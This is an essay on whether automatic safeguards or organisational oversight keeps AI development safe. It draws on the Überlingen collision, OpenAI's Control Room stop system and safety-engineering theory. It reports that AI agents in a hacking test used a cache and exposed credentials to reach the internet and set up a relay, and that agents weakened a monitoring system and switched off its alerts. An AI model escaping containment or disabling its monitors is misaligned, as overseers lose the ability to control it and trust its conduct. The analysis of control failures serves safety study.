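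A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the TCAS on their plane told them to climb, and the TCAS on the cargo plane told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided about half a minute later. The controller did not know what TCAS had told the crews because the system did not send its instructions to his screen.

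TCAS worked as designed, and following it would have prevented the collision. But the German accident investigators found in 2004 that the international rules on how crews should use it were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection. Eighteen months before the collision, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS, but the rules were still unclear when the collision happened.

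The International Civil Aviation Organization revised its rules in 2003 to make clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Airbus later offered an autopilot that carries out the manoeuvre itself. Both changes rightly favour the machine, because in the last seconds before a collision TCAS has fresher information about the two aircraft than the controller has, and it coordinates their manoeuvres.

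But TCAS could not itself establish that its instructions took precedence over a controller's. People had to agree on that rule and teach it to every airline, and they did so after the accident. A better TCAS would not have corrected the conditions in Zurich either. The controller was working two stations alone because his employer tolerated letting the second controller rest, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines. Controllers at a neighbouring centre saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

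An AI company needs similar rules for conflicts between people and monitors. In Control Room, either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, even if the other has found no problem. The company also has to decide whether a researcher may register the same job again ten minutes after a stop.

### The decisions that remain

The usual reply to the technical position is that automation shifts the dependence on an organisation to earlier decisions rather than removing it. People choose where a safeguard applies, who gets an exception, how many false stops are tolerable, and who maintains it. These decisions weaken the technical case to different degrees.

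Where a safeguard applies matters most, because an automatic stop does nothing where it does not apply. In July, OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the hacking tests, so a faster shutdown would not have helped because no monitor would have triggered it. Control Room improves on this by placing the check in the inference engine. Raj reports that OpenAI considers individual research jobs unsuitable for critical protections because they are decentralised and change often, while the engines have a few uniform code paths. A few engineers can therefore protect thousands of jobs. Even so, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company continually checks whether anyone is running models outside the system.

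Exceptions are harder to eliminate because there is usually a good reason for them. Before July, OpenAI's network rules varied by job because only some tasks needed web pages or software packages. On 26 May, agents in one research job reached the internet through a cache that OpenAI had provided for controlled access. They used exposed login details they found there to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI now forbids direct internet access for high-risk work, but may still allow other jobs to fetch live web pages, case by case. Someone has to judge each case, and the request will usually come from a colleague with a deadline.

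Designers of an automatic safeguard choose how many false stops to tolerate, even if they don't do so openly. Uber's engineers made this choice when they programmed the test car to wait a second before reacting to an imminent collision. Control Room involves a similar trade-off because it is "fail-closed", meaning that every request for model output is refused if the service breaks down. If it were available 99.9% of the time, OpenAI's researchers would lose almost nine hours of work a year. Letting requests through during a breakdown would avoid this loss, but it would also give an agent a reason to cause a breakdown. The Insider reports that the fail-closed mode applied first to research on frontier models and was due to cover the rest within days. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many stops were false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how tempting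 it may become to bypass it.

Maintenance is the least visible of these tasks. In September, an automatic stop failed and engineers had to end the training run by hand. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off some of its alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Someone therefore has to check that a safeguard still works, even when it shows no sign of trouble. OpenAI's technical report mentions automated probes that regularly test whether controls are operating. These can do much of the checking, as long as someone acts on a failed test.

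### One careful decision or constant vigilance

Even if all of this is true, a defender of automation can argue that making a careful decision in advance is easier than staying constantly vigilant. Engineers can configure a network during working hours, ask a colleague to check it and test the result, whereas someone responding to an incident at 3 a.m. has to act without the same time, review or testing.

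An invented example shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose a reviewer stops 60% of hazards, each independently of the others, while engineers have a 90% chance of configuring a block correctly. A correct block stops every hazard and a faulty one stops none. Over 100 hazards, the average number missed is 40 for the reviewer and ten for the block. The difference is even greater if a single miss would be a catastrophe, because the block has a 90% chance of stopping all 100 hazards and the reviewer has almost no chance.

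But the system around the block changes. Suppose that each month brings a 2% chance that an update or a new exception silently disables it. After n months without a check, the chance that it still works is

0.9 × 0.98ⁿ

which falls to 60% after about 20 months. From then on, the block is no more likely than the tired reviewer to stop the next hazard. If engineers test it every month and repair what they find, it works about 99% of the time. The test also exposes a mistake in the original configuration.

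So the objection is largely right for hazards that engineers can test for. An organisation still has to keep up a dull routine, though not make one perfect decision, and a monthly test with a known correct answer is much easier to sustain than unbroken attention. The test can also be scheduled, and a manager or auditor can check whether somebody did it.

The objection is weaker where nobody knows in advance what to block. OpenAI observed failures in its long-running model that its tests before deployment had not captured, so even careful engineers could not have configured a filter for them. Manheim and Homewood base their doubts about limits set in advance on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within bounds. In that theory, controlling a system requires knowing the system and having enough feedback about what it is doing.

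Someone may also have to make many decisions instead of one. Help Net Security reports that in August, after OpenAI suspended risky uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, it assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. If 500 jobs need separate approval, the approver has something like the alert queue to work through again. Automation saves the most judgement when one rule covers many jobs.

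### OpenAI's layers of November 2026

In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says it combines four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. It concluded from the July incident that it could not rely on sandboxing alone. How much each protection contributes depends on where the model is.

During research, the main safeguard is containment. Frontier models train without live internet access, in sandboxes that use restricted permissions, virtual machines, and network and cloud-provider boundaries. Once employees start using a model, they may give it access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and other internal systems. The OpenAI post says the company then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. For publicly released models, it adds protections against misuse by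 customers.

This order makes sense, but hard barriers weaken as a model becomes useful. Restricting a model's access limits both the harm and the work it can do. An employee's coding agent needs many of the permissions that would let it cause damage, so the company has to rely more on judging what the agent does with them and less on a simple rule about where it may go. Automatic safeguards are therefore likely to remain strongest in training and testing, where OpenAI's worst failure happened.

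### Safety and the system around the model

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the most general version of the organisational view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, and that its parts can all work as specified and still cause an accident together. TCAS over Überlingen is a good example. Her method treats an accident as a failure of control. Each controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate picture of the process it controls. Managers and regulators are controllers too, because they set the limits for engineers and operators.

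She lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and all four apply to automatic shutdown. The action may be missing when the system needs it, as when a monitor never orders a stop. It may do harm, as when a stop takes down the hospital's appointments. It may come too early or too late, as when a stop comes after the records have gone, and a faster switch improves only this timing. It may also end too soon or last too long, as when the system restarts before anyone has fixed the cause.

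Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a narrower argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, and the harmful part may be a link that somebody adds later. A filter on the model must therefore either block many harmless requests or let some harmful ones through. They conclude that defences belong mainly where the context is visible, for instance in email systems that detect malicious links.

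This argument counts against relying on a model's refusals, but not against automatic safeguards in general, which include spam filters. It also fits misuse better than it fits the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents had no deceitful user and could see what they were attacking. The company's later tests suggested that instructions and surrounding software could greatly reduce the agents' tendency to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still applies to the hacking itself, since the same task that was assigned inside the test was a crime outside it.

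Manheim and Homewood question whether the supervision that companies and laws describe exists. They object that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as effective without offering evidence. An overseer would need to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its parts and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. They accept, however, that limits set in advance are sometimes the only practical option, because the system is too fast for people or constant review would cost too much.

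Leveson would have a developer analyse the whole chain of control, from its own board to the stop button. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more defences outside the model, including in the systems it could harm. Manheim and Homewood would first ask the developer to show that its supervision can work, and some uses might fail that test. All three positions give reasons to doubt a claim of safety that rests only on an automatic block, or only on the person watching it, but none gives a reason to remove a block that works.

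### The best reply for automation

Technical optimists' best argument is that automated safeguards still depend on organisations, but for tasks that organisations do better. A company that is poor at answering alerts at night may be quite good at testing a firewall every month. It is also easier to hire a few excellent engineers for one central system than to have an excellent responder on every shift.

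Since 2014, for example, many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved at least ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness and could not have responded to a warning. Its designers tried to keep it from interfering with normal flying, because they expected pilots to switch it off if it did.

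The example also shows the limit of the reply, because it depends on clear conditions. The ground does not move, the terrain map is accurate, and flying into a hillside is never part of the mission. Some conditions in AI development are almost as clear. If a training job that should have no internet access reaches an outside address, software can detect this and stop the job without understanding why it happened. "Misaligned behaviour" has no such clear boundary, particularly in a test that asks agents to attack software.

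The alert of 27 June fell between the two. An automatic rule against hacking would have been useless in ExploitGym, and engineers would have had to exempt the test from it. A rule to stop any run whose agents used the package service to reach the rest of the research network would have worked, even if the responders never understood what the agents were doing. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write that rule before 27 June, and the team that had seen the message board in May was best placed to suggest it.
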